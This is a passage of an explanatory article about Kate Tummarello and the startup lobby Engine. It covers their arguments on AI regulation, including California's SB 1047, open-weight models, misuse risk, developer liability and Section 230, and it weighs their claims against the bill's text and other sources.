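# Kate Tummarello and Engine on AI regulation, from California's SB 1047 to open models, liability and copyright

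## Who Kate Tummarello is and whom Engine speaks for

Kate Tummarello is the executive director of Engine, a non-profit in Washington that lobbies, files regulatory comments and publishes research on technology policy on behalf of startups. Since 2023, artificial intelligence has taken up a growing share of that work. Engine opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and has made similar arguments about open models, legal liability, state AI laws and copyright. Most of its texts are unsigned or signed by other staff, so the views in them are Engine's and can only sometimes be shown to be hers.

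Tummarello came to the subject as a reporter for Communications Daily, The Hill and Politico. In an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, she recalled that within months of starting at a Washington newspaper she was helping to cover the protests against the Stop Online Piracy Act, a 2011 copyright bill that failed after websites went dark to oppose it. Engine grew out of the same fight and opened in San Francisco in December 2011. Tummarello left journalism for EFF, where she worked on surveillance reform, then joined Engine in 2017. She became its policy director in 2019, responsible for privacy, telecommunications and intermediary liability (when an online service is legally liable for what its users post). Engine's announcement of her promotion to executive director is undated, but the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Engine Advocacy* place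 the promotion in 2020, since that year's return lists both her and her predecessor, Evan Engstrom, in the post.

Engine's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) lists a staff of six. That year they sent comments on AI to the White House science office, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency and the Copyright Office. They also brought eight founders from four states to Washington to lobby for a federal privacy law, arranged 18 meetings between startups and members of Congress, and published profiles of 33 companies and organisations. Engine also files court briefs and issues an annual policy agenda in which a founder comments on every issue. Its methods have changed little since 2023, and its news feed for spring 2026 reports another founders' visit, this time about access to capital. In her letter introducing the 2023 report, Tummarello wrote that startups in Engine's network had used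 AI for years, "often in innocuous and behind-the-scenes ways", while lawmakers had come to focus on a small set of uses.

### Basic terms

A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses it in a product or service. A startup that sells scheduling software to clinics and pays for access to another company's language model is a deployer. If it then fine-tunes the model, training it further on its own appointment records to fit it to that narrower job, any law that places duties on developers has to settle whether the startup has become a developer. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that others can run and modify it. Engine usually says "open source". The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access.

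Engine's *The pro-startup policy agenda to power AI innovation* says the typical AI startup takes a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by someone else, and fine-tunes it into its own service. This explains why Engine cares so much about rules for developers even when few startups are the developers being regulated. The agenda also calls for a single national set of AI rules, achieved "through federal preemption, if necessary", meaning that federal law would override state law. Engine calls the alternative, in which states set different rules on the same subject, a patchwork.

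### A budget of $55,000 a month

All of Engine's AI positions rest on the premise that rules lawmakers write with the largest firms in mind also affect small ones, which cannot absorb the cost. Engine's *Startup Policy Agenda* (2025) cites third-party audits and licensing requirements as examples. A large company can handle these through its existing compliance department, while a startup has to pay for outside help.

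That is the direct form of the argument, and anyone can check it by reading whether a bill covers the startup. But Engine also argues that laws burden companies they exempt. In a Supreme Court brief against the social media laws of Texas and Florida, Engine acknowledged that both laws have size thresholds that spare startups. It objected that founders planning to grow take those thresholds into account long before they reach them. Suppliers can also pass costs on to startups. *Tools to Compete*, which Engine wrote with the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that regulation that makes startups' tools more expensive forces new companies to find more money sooner. These indirect effects are plausible, but they depend on how founders and suppliers respond, so proving them takes evidence about behaviour as well as evidence that startups are poor.

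To show how little money startups have, Engine often cites its estimate that the average seed-stage startup has about $55,000 a month to cover all its costs. A seed round is the first formal investment in a company, in which investors exchange money for a share of it or for debt that can turn into one. The figure comes from Engine's *The State of the Startup Ecosystem*, an April 2021 report that used data from the research firm Startup Genome. The mean American seed round in 2018 was about $1.2 million, and a startup waited 22 months on average for its next round, which works out to roughly $55,000 a month, or $655,000 a year. A software engineer in Silicon Valley cost over $120,000 a year at the time, so the whole budget would have paid for about five of them, with nothing left for lawyers, marketing or rent.

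Engine compares the costs of regulation with this number. Its research on privacy law, for instance, put the cost of complying with each additional state's rules at $15,000 to $60,000, or about a week's money to slightly more than a month's. "Margins in the startup world are very narrow," Tummarello says in *Engine gives startups a voice in technology policy*, an article by Stand Together, the philanthropy that supported the research.

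The figure covers only startups with outside investors whose rounds were reported, and Startup Genome also removed every round under $125,000. Engine acknowledged when it released the report that the vast majority of startups raise no money this way and probably have less to spend. Even among funded startups, the mean overstates what a typical one has. The median seed round in 2018 was $740,000, or about $34,000 a month over the same 22 months. All of this helps Engine's case, since the typical startup has less money than the figure suggests.

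The number has other limits in an argument about AI. It counts a single investment round and leaves out any income from sales. It is in 2018 dollars and predates the boom in generative AI, yet Engine was still citing it in 2025. AI companies may also not resemble the average. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out in the podcast *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025) that some of them take in large investments "right out of the gate" because computing power and talent cost so much. The $55,000 budget is a fair picture of a small company building on somebody else's model, but it has little to do with a company that trains one of the largest models itself.

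### Who pays for Engine

Engine consists of a lobbying arm, Engine Advocacy, and a linked research foundation. In 2024, according to filings on ProPublica, Engine Advocacy took in $812,360, including $810,000 in contributions, and spent $974,984. Those figures understate the whole operation, since Tummarello received $88,000 from Engine Advocacy that year and another $132,000 from related organisations. The filings do not identify donors.

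Google is one of Engine's funders. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, its 2025 list of groups that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its American policy team, includes Engine Advocacy and CCIA, Engine's co-author on *Tools to Compete*. The list gives no amounts and has hundreds of entries, including the American Civil Liberties Union and many local chambers of commerce, so Engine's inclusion reveals little about how much it depends on Google's money. The best account of its other donors is The Intercept's *An Advocacy Group for Startups Is Funded by Google* (2018). Engine told The Intercept that its funders had included Apple, Facebook, T-Mobile, Sprint, Etsy, Bloomberg, and the Koch and Knight foundations, but declined to give exact sums or a complete list. Stand Together Trust, part of Charles Koch's philanthropic network, has said that it funds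 Engine, and the Kauffman Foundation gave a two-year grant for work on founders from underrepresented groups.

Large technology companies have paid for Engine's work, and at least one still did in 2025. The harsher charge is that Engine exists to serve them. *The Lobbyist in the Garage* (2018), by the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, called Engine "little more than a creation" of Google. The group had found an invitation to Engine's launch party that credited a Google policy manager, Derek Slater, with starting the organisation and asked guests to reply to a Google email address. It also listed many issues, from patents and piracy to visas, on which Engine had lobbied for what Google wanted. The Intercept confirmed that all three of Engine's founders had worked at Google. Two former Google employees, Derek Parham and Josh Mendelsohn, were still among the five directors on Engine's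 2024 tax return.

The critics also explained why a large company would want such an ally. Rick Lane, a former lobbyist for 21st Century Fox, told The Intercept that lobbyists get nowhere by warning Congress that a bill will hurt Google, but can succeed by warning that it will hurt startups. Lane had worked against Google on changes to Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for users' posts. Mary Mazzio, a filmmaker who campaigned for the same changes, described Engine as a puppet and Google as the puppeteer.

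Engstrom, answering for Engine, said it bases its positions on the interests of startups and the feedback it gets from them. Engine said that Slater had helped start the group but never held a formal role. Its best example of independence was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2014 Engine endorsed strict federal regulation of broadband while Google stayed fairly quiet. Engine and Google both pointed out that Campaign for Accountability took major funding from Oracle, which was then in a long legal battle with Google. Oracle said it was not involved in the report and had never heard of Engine. Google states on its *Transparency* page, updated in February 2026, that it respects the freedom of the groups it supports to set their own agendas.

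Tummarello had encountered a version of this accusation before she joined Engine. When EFF asked her what Congress misunderstood about digital-rights groups, she said members too easily assumed that tech companies were using the groups to amplify their own lobbying. She said the groups reached their positions independently and sometimes happened to agree with the industry.

The documents about Engine's founding are good evidence of where it came from, but much weaker evidence of who decides its policy today, because organizations can also take the same position when they share an interest. The question is especially hard to settle for acquisitions. In 2018 critics complained that Engine kept silent about big companies buying up their small rivals. It has since taken a side, warning the antitrust authorities in 2023 against making acquisitions slower or more expensive. That position suits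 Google, but it may also suit founders: in a 2019 survey of startup executives that Engine cites, half named being acquired as their long-term goal, against 18 percent who hoped to go public. Engine's statistical evidence for the policy is weaker than it looks. It found a strong correlation between the number of acquisitions and the amount of venture investment (an R² of 0.899, where 1 would be a perfect fit) and took this as confirmation that money from sales flows back into new companies. But both series grew from 2008 to 2018, and two things that rise together will correlate whether or not one causes the other.

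### "Little tech" and the founders themselves

Since these accusations, the startup argument has gained a richer sponsor, Andreessen Horowitz, and a label, "little tech", which the firm popularised for startups as a political interest distinct from the large technology companies. In the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Perault makes a case for little tech that is close to Engine's. He had worked at Meta, whose policy team grew from about a dozen people to several hundred. The companies he deals with now may have no policy staff and no general counsel, so an audit or impact assessment that Meta could handle would take people away from building the product. He wants regulators to leave the development of models alone and pursue harmful uses, mostly under existing law.

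An investment firm has a financial interest in saying this, since it owns shares in companies that lighter rules would help. "Little" is also a loose term when a new AI company can raise a very large sum in its first round. Engine distances itself somewhat from the phrase. In its 2025 agenda, it puts "little tech" in quotation marks, says that "no one can credibly speak for all" of little tech, and describes itself as neither a trade association with members nor an investor with portfolio companies.

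The disclaimer is candid, but it leaves unclear how well Engine represents startups' views. A trade association has members who can vote out its leaders or stop paying. Engine works with what it calls a community of thousands of startups, but they pay no compulsory dues, and in the early years a company could join by filling in a web form. Engine's evidence of what they think consists of letters, profiles and testimony from founders who chose to take part or whom Engine chose to feature. One of them, Vance Reavie of the Arkansas marketing company Junction AI, complains in the 2025 agenda of "an overemphasis on worst-case disaster scenarios" and asks lawmakers to see first what existing law can do. His view may well be common, but we can't tell how common from a publication that features one founder per issue.

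Outside evidence is scarce, and no independent survey of founders' views on AI rules appears to exist. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* describes the closest substitute, a roundtable held in New York on June 3, 2026. Josh Schwartz, chief executive of the startup Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible for a company to comply with every privacy law that might apply to it, and others feared that regulation would protect big tech companies. This is what Engine would predict. However, there were only a handful of guests, and the event's sponsor was the American Innovators Network, which campaigns under the "little tech" label. Dmitri Mirakyan, co-founder of the startup Creed, agreed that some people were using regulation to raise barriers to entry, but thought the most valuable AI law would help workers change careers.

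## The case against California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have put safety duties on developers of the most expensive AI models. California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. LegiScan (2024) lists ten amended versions between March 20 and August 22. The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed it on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

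Engine mostly works on federal policy but made an exception for this bill because of its possible effects on startups generally. On August 6, Engine (2024) wrote to Wiener, encouraging his fellow legislators to oppose the bill. Nathan Lindfors, Engine's policy director, signed the letter. Tummarello does not appear in the letter or in Engine's newsletter items about the bill.

### What the bill required

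The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model was itself covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer estimated these costs. In June 2024, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that training the most advanced existing models had used roughly a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

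Before a developer trained such a model, the bill required it to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and publish a written safety protocol explaining how it would test for dangers. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. The bill barred developers from releasing a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and let employees raise concerns without retaliation.

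The bill set a high threshold for critical harm, which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. Other harms of comparable severity counted too, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

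California's Attorney General would have enforced these duties in civil court. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that barely crossed the cost threshold, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. The Attorney General could also have sought damages.

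The treatment of modified copies mattered most for open models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model below the fine-tuning threshold did not become a developer or take on a developer's duties. The original developer had to take reasonable care that such copies, which the bill called derivatives, did not pose an unreasonable risk either, but it only had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The clause on fine-tuned copies probably contains a drafting error. Read literally, it covers only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, which leaves out the cheap ones that startups make.

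### Judging safety before training

Engine objected that the bill required "a safety determination at the outset", before training, and that a developer certifying a model it had not yet built could only guess. That had been a fair criticism in the spring. Under the June 5 version, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" by determining before training that its model would have no hazardous capabilities. Without the exemption, it could not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Claiming the exemption was optional, and the bill forgave honest mistakes that a developer reported promptly. But the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer would have to train a model before it could test whether the model qualified. The Assembly committee's staff, who favoured the bill, also found the rules confusing, and the committee's June amendments removed both the exemption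 and the restriction on training.

When Engine wrote, the current version of the bill was the one the California Legislature had amended on July 3, which no longer required this determination. Instead, developers would certify their compliance within 30 days *after* releasing a model. Engine seems to have worked partly from old material. Its letter uses a title that the bill had dropped by June, ending in "Systems Act" instead of "Models Act". It also quotes Wiener from an April analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), which covered the March 20 version. But Engine had seen some of the newer text, because it discussed the regulators' power to change the thresholds, which the June amendments introduced.

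A narrower form of the objection was valid on August 6. The July 3 version still required developers, before training a model, to write a protocol identifying "specific tests and test results" sufficient to give reasonable assurance of safety. Choosing tests for a model whose abilities nobody has seen involves some guesswork. However, under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* cites this clause against opponents who claimed that developers would have to prove or guarantee safety.

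Even so, the bill's supporters made a concession on testing. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. He explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that developers would now record their specific tests before release instead of before training, because "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront". The same amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the most common standard in liability law. Wiener was responding to many critics, and there is no sign that Engine's letter in particular prompted the change.

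Three days after the letter, Engine's *Startup News Digest 08/09/24* (2024) called the bill a "broad preclearance regulatory system". This was wrong. The bill required developers to file their protocols with a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, but they did not have to wait for its approval before training or releasing a model.

### Liability and modified copies

Engine objected that the bill applied penalties to developers "rather than to problematic end uses or users". This objection applied more strongly to the July 3 text than to the final one. Under the July 3 text, the Attorney General could seek the 10 and 30 percent fines for any violation from 2026 onward, even if no one had been harmed, and developers had to guard against harms that their models merely "enabled". The August amendments limited those fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger and changed "enabled"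 to "materially enabled". For example, Calvin said, if a malicious actor modified a safe model into a dangerous one but could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible.

Developers still owed a duty of care over what other people might do with their models, which is much harder to meet for an open model than a closed one. The best evidence comes from the Assembly committee's staff, who noted that the original developer would be responsible for copies that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed for the bill to cover a model. But small amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. According to OpenAI, the change begins after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Leaked specifications for GPT-4 suggested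 that its original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a range of modifications. A closed model's developer can at least refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer, but an open model's developer can't recall the weights after publishing them.

The bill's supporters answered in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it for safety and reasonably determining that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This is accurate, but the tests had to account for how others might modify the model. The supporters had a stronger case on shutdown. Open-source programmers had feared that the bill would force developers to build a kill switch into every model, but the June amendments made clear that a developer could put the shutdown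 mechanism in its own hardware and had no duty to shut down copies on other people's machines.

Engine argued that developers facing new liability would build fewer models or stop publishing the ones they built, and that startups that depend on those models would then face higher prices and less choice. The first claim is plausible, particularly for open models, but Engine didn't estimate how many models developers would withhold or what the loss would cost a startup. Meta, a leading publisher of open models, opposed the bill and said in a statement quoted by CalMatters (2024) that the bill would break from California's "long tradition of fostering open-source innovation". Meta's opposition doesn't show that it would have stopped publishing models because of the bill.

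Wiener thought the burden was small. He called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. CalMatters reports that major companies had agreed with the White House and foreign governments to test their models for dangerous capabilities. If they were going to run the tests anyway, requiring them would give companies little reason to publish fewer models. This answers the complaint about compliance costs better than the one about liability, because the voluntary commitments did not carry the bill's penalty of 10 percent of a company's computing costs.

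Engine also warned that developers might move their work out of California. Wiener, responding to similar opposition from OpenAI, called this argument "tired". The bill's definition of a developer did not depend on where a company had its offices, so relocating might not have ended a company's duties. To avoid them, the company would probably also have had to withdraw its models from California, giving up a large market.

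### What $100 million means to a startup

Engine puts a seed-stage startup's costs at $55,000 a month. At that rate, it would take about 150 years to spend $100 million, and 15 years to reach even the $10 million fine-tuning threshold. No ordinary seed-stage startup would have come near either one. Wiener had said that the bill would apply only to "a very small handful" of developers, and Engine conceded in its letter that he had "accurately noted" this about the present. The case against the bill therefore rests on indirect effects and the possibility that startups would come under it later.

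Engine warned that the bill might regulate fine-tuning and other modifications that startups make to open models. It had more reason to worry about future coverage in early August than after the bill was amended later that month. The July 3 version set the threshold for fine-tuning at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, with no dollar minimum, and would have let regulators lower that threshold from 2027. The immediate risk was slight, because fine-tuning on that scale cost an estimated $21 million to $33 million at 2024 prices, based on two rough estimates for 10²⁶ operations in thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum that no agency could change.

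A few startups might still have crossed the main threshold. A startup that spent over $100 million training a single model would have been a covered developer regardless of its age, but it could also have afforded an auditor.

### Falling prices and moving thresholds

Engine argued that the thresholds were arbitrary and that, because computing costs fall over time, a limit that spares startups now might later cover them. This would be true of a law with only a compute threshold, because a small company will eventually be able to afford 10²⁶ operations. But for a model to meet SB 1047's threshold, its training also had to cost more than $100 million, and under that condition falling prices narrow the bill's coverage.

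If 10²⁶ operations cost $110 million, the higher of the two 2024 estimates, any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is covered. If the price falls to $50 million, training has to take more than 2 × 10²⁶ operations to cost over $100 million, so a model just above the original threshold is no longer covered. At $10 million, the threshold rises to 10²⁷ operations. The blogger thezvi considered this a serious weakness and expected it to appear almost immediately, since the lower estimate, $70 million, was already under the limit. Better algorithms would make it worse, because developers would get more capable models from the same amount of computing. On this view, the bill was likely to fail by missing dangerous models, which is close to the opposite of Engine's worry.

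Engine also feared that regulators might raise the thresholds to follow the most advanced models, "leading more activities and entities to be impacted", or lower them to bring in more companies. But raising a threshold takes models out of the law. The final bill did allow a state agency to lower the compute thresholds, or raise them, from 2027 with the approval of a nine-member board, but the agency could adjust the $100 million and $10 million thresholds only for inflation. Even if it had cut the compute threshold to almost nothing, a company that spent $5 million training a model would have stayed exempt. Only the legislature could have changed that, and it could equally have passed a new law.

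The word "arbitrary" is easier to justify. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, as the Assembly committee's staff acknowledged. They thought that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm and that models trained with 10²⁶ might prove harmless, so they wanted regulators to be able to update the threshold. Engine preferred to regulate "problematic outputs or high-risk applications" and leave the technology itself alone. That would be awkward for its constituents, because a law about risky applications would apply directly to many startups that SB 1047 exempted.

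### Other states and CalCompute

The letter's last objection was that the bill would add to a patchwork of state AI rules. Other states might well have copied it, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought in July that it could serve as a model for others even if it failed in California. But a typical startup would have had no duties under SB 1047 or under similar laws with the same thresholds in other states. Only the few companies training the largest models would have had to reconcile them. SB 1047 also would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

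Engine liked one part of the bill, CalCompute, a proposed public cloud computing cluster. It said public computing resources could help startups understand advanced models, train talent and turn research into products. Wiener had also cited CalCompute in arguing that the bill was good for innovation, saying it would let startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing large AI systems. Engine wanted the legislature to pursue the idea through a separate bill, SB 893, without SB 1047's safety rules.

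CalCompute, Wiener's most concrete offer to startups, had shrunk by the time the bill passed. The July 3 version required a state department to hire consultants to create the cluster. The final version created a 14-member consortium to write a framework for one, preferably at the University of California, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget. Wiener revived the idea in 2025 in SB 53, his next bill on frontier models.

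### The joint letter and the veto

Engine still opposed the bill after the August amendments. Later that month it joined seven other organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, in asking Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter was published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association. The signatories acknowledged that the bill's supporters had made changes in good faith but said its basic fault was still that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". They also complained, fairly, that CalCompute was now "a mere feasibility study".

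The signatories' other arguments were weaker. They called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet used a foundation model to cause mass casualties, and they cited research concluding that models like ChatGPT posed no existential threat. But the bill covered models about ten times larger than any in existence, so the record of existing models was limited reassurance. Waiting for an example would also mean waiting for a mass-casualty attack. The signatories also argued that cloud providers negotiate so many private discounts that nobody could determine an "average market price", which would leave developers subject to "regulatory whim". This was a real problem for a company spending close to $100 million, but the bill relied on the developer's own reasonable estimate, and the uncertainty could hardly matter to a startup spending a thousandth as much.

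In its newsletter item *Veto of controversial AI bill opens door to better approaches*, Engine wrote that startups were "breathing a sigh of relief". It presented Newsom's veto as a response to the bill being too broad, quoting his complaint that it would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". Newsom, like Engine, wanted rules that took account of how people use an AI system and how risky that use is.

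But Newsom's veto message also criticised the bill for being too narrow. Its complaint about basic functions concerned those performed by large systems, a qualification that Engine's quotation leaves out. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and warned that smaller, specialised ones could be as dangerous or more so. He thought a law that ignored them might give the public a false sense of security. Engine did not mention this objection, which seems to conflict with its interests, because a law based on it could cover small developers that SB 1047 had deliberately left out. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group to draw up a new framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

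## Open models and responsibility for misuse

Engine's complaint that SB 1047 penalised developers instead of wrongdoers was partly an argument about open models. If developers are held responsible for what others do with a model, publishing its weights becomes a legal risk, and startups lose a cheap model to build on. Engine predicted in *AI Essentials*, a blog post written soon after Newsom's veto, that under SB 1047's approach "no developer would open source their AI models".

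"No developer" is too strong. A developer's risk depends on the standard of care and the harms covered, and SB 1047 would have required reasonable care against very large harms. But the argument is broadly right, and its importance depends on how much startups gain from open models and how much harm those models do.

### What an open model saves

On March 27, Engine (2024) sent comments on open models to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Engine wrote that computing power is the largest cost of developing AI and that some AI startups spend more than 80 percent of the capital they have raised on it. Spending 80 percent of the average seed round, about $1.2 million, would leave a startup $240,000 for everything else, or about $11,000 a month until the next round. A startup that fine-tunes published weights avoids most of the cost of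 training. Engine expected open models to bring savings like those from open-source software, which it said had helped cut the cost of starting a software company by "multiple orders of magnitude".

Engine gave no figure for what any particular startup saves. It linked to profiles of nine companies that use AI. One is Enployable, a Virginia firm that matches job candidates with employers, but Engine did not say whether the firm builds on an open model. The profiles date from November 2020 to January 2023, before most of today's open language models existed.

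The comparison with software is also loose. An open-source program costs almost nothing to run, while a startup has to pay for computing power every time a customer uses its model. A startup that can't afford to train a model can also pay for access to a closed one, so the saving that matters is the difference between the cost of running an open model and the cost of that access. Engine didn't estimate this difference.

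### Losing access to a model

Startups may also want the weights because a supplier can withdraw a closed model. In early June 2026, Anthropic released two frontier models after working with the government. Later that week the Trump administration, citing security risks, issued export-control directives that led the company to take both models offline for almost three weeks. A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which performs nearly as well as the leading American models, and in late July it published the weights. Some officials asserted that Moonshot had copied abilities from Anthropic's most powerful model through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. This allegation gave officials who already wanted to limit access to Chinese models, including open ones, another argument for doing so.

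In *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness*, a post from about the end of July, Engine objected to how the government was making these decisions. It asked for a predictable and accountable process, as transparent as the sensitive information allows, and for responses proportionate to the risk. It also asked policymakers to stop confusing distillation with openness. Distillation is a way of training a model, open source is a way of distributing one, and developers of closed models use distillation too.

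Engine accepted that the government's safety and national security concerns "have merit" and that export controls, sanctions and import restrictions "could be valid tools". But it did not say how much evidence the government should need before restricting a model, or whether it would accept a ban on Kimi K3 if the allegations were true. Even under an orderly ban, a startup that had built its product on Kimi K3 would lose the model, though with more warning.

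The Anthropic shutdown supports open weights more strongly than Engine's post suggests. Businesses that relied on the two models could only wait, while a startup running an open model on its own servers would have kept working. A government can forbid people to use published weights but can't switch off their copies, and unfortunately that includes copies held by criminals.

### The security case against publishing weights

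The developer of a closed model has several chances to stop an attacker. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, screen inputs and outputs, and close suspicious accounts. If it finds a problem after release, it can change the model for everyone at once. An attacker with an open model runs a private copy that nobody else monitors, and can remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The developer can't recall published weights, so it has to decide whether to publish them based on tests that may have missed something.

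In *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, Schneier argues that limits set by large companies might gain society "a few months at best", because they will not bind open models that people run locally. He also does not think developers can solve the problem by making models incapable of hacking, because a model needs the same knowledge to find and repair a flaw as to exploit it.

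Recent evidence confirms that attackers use open models. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to automated hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide illicit access to closed models.

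The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, so its finding can't show how many would have failed without published weights. It also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools have so far done harm by making ordinary attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which competes with open models, expects much worse. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, quotes his warning of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from increasingly powerful open models.

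Engine replies that the risk of misuse is inherent in AI and not specific to open models. The NCSC's reference to resellers partly supports this, since attackers evidently get hold of closed models too. But the developer of a closed model can cut off a reseller's access if it discovers the reseller.

Engine's other reply is that more people can examine an open model and find its problems. This works well for accidental faults. If outside researchers find that a model is biased against some job applicants, its developer can publish a corrected version. An honest startup will want to install it, but an attacker has no reason to. Outsiders may also have less to examine than they need, because, as Engine acknowledges, some developers publish the weights but withhold the code or training data.

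Open models can also give defenders a cheap tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged that capable open models probably made it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. In September 2026, however, the agency's Dave Chismon warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, added that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks, though the NCSC reported a rise two months later.

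Scrutiny therefore addresses the worry about defective models much better than the worry about deliberate misuse of working ones. Engine relies on enforcing the law against users who deliberately misuse models. Its comments to the NTIA give the example of racial discrimination, which remains illegal when a company uses AI to discriminate. The Justice Department can find and sue a lender that discriminates, but it may never identify a hacker abroad. The hacker's victim then has to bear the loss or recover it from someone else who helped make the harm possible.

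### Section 230 and its limits

Section 230 usually rules out suing a website over its users' harmful posts. The law's central provision, which Stanger (2024) quoted in testimony to Congress, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". Congress passed the law in 1996 after two court decisions gave online services a reason not to moderate. One court found that CompuServe, which did not moderate, was not liable for users' material, and another held Prodigy liable because it did moderate.

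Tummarello (2024) gave her own views on this subject on May 22, when she testified before a House subcommittee against a proposal to let Section 230 expire in a little over 18 months. She argued that the First Amendment protects most of the posts people complain about, and that even before 1996 courts recognised that a bookshop can't know what is on every page it sells. Section 230 lets a website reach the same result without a long lawsuit, and she described it as "a faster, more efficient way to reach an inevitable legal conclusion".

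For startups, the cost of a lawsuit matters most. Tummarello said that defending a case could cost tens of thousands of dollars even with Section 230, and hundreds of thousands without it, compared with a seed-stage startup's budget of $55,000 a month. Plaintiffs often pay their lawyers only from what they win, while defendants must pay from the first day. The cheapest option for a startup is therefore usually to delete whatever someone threatens to sue over. One of her examples was a site where wheelchair users review the accessibility of public places. Without Section 230, a restaurant with no accessible toilet could threaten to sue the site over a truthful review.

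In her spoken *Statement Before the House Communications and Technology Subcommittee on Section 230* (2024), Tummarello also described relying on online communities, often on small platforms, after losing a pregnancy in 2022. She argued that such platforms could not survive repeated lawsuits from people who wanted posts about reproductive health removed.

Tummarello mentioned AI only as a tool for moderating content. Her point about costs applies equally to an AI startup, which can't afford a long lawsuit whether it is over a chatbot's answer or a user's review. Her point about authorship doesn't apply, because a model generates its own output, whereas a user writes a post. Carson (2026), president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told a Senate committee that a company chooses its model's training data, trains the model and sets how it operates, so the output is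 not information from "another" provider. He thought Section 230 might still protect a website that hosts posts its users wrote with AI.

A German court reached a similar conclusion in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers. The court treated the summaries as Google's own words, though its ruling does not bind American courts.

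There is also no "inevitable legal conclusion" about AI that immunity could speed up. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, from August 2026, reported that a dozen lawsuits alleged ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harms. Immunity would decide such cases before courts had worked out the rules. Carson thinks Congress made that mistake in 1996, and that courts made it worse by protecting websites that knew about specific harmful posts and left them up.

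The developer of an open model neither hosts nor sees the model's output. A startup that runs the model on its own servers produces the text. The developer is more like the maker of a component than a publisher, so negligence and product liability are better guides than Section 230.

### The argument over developer liability

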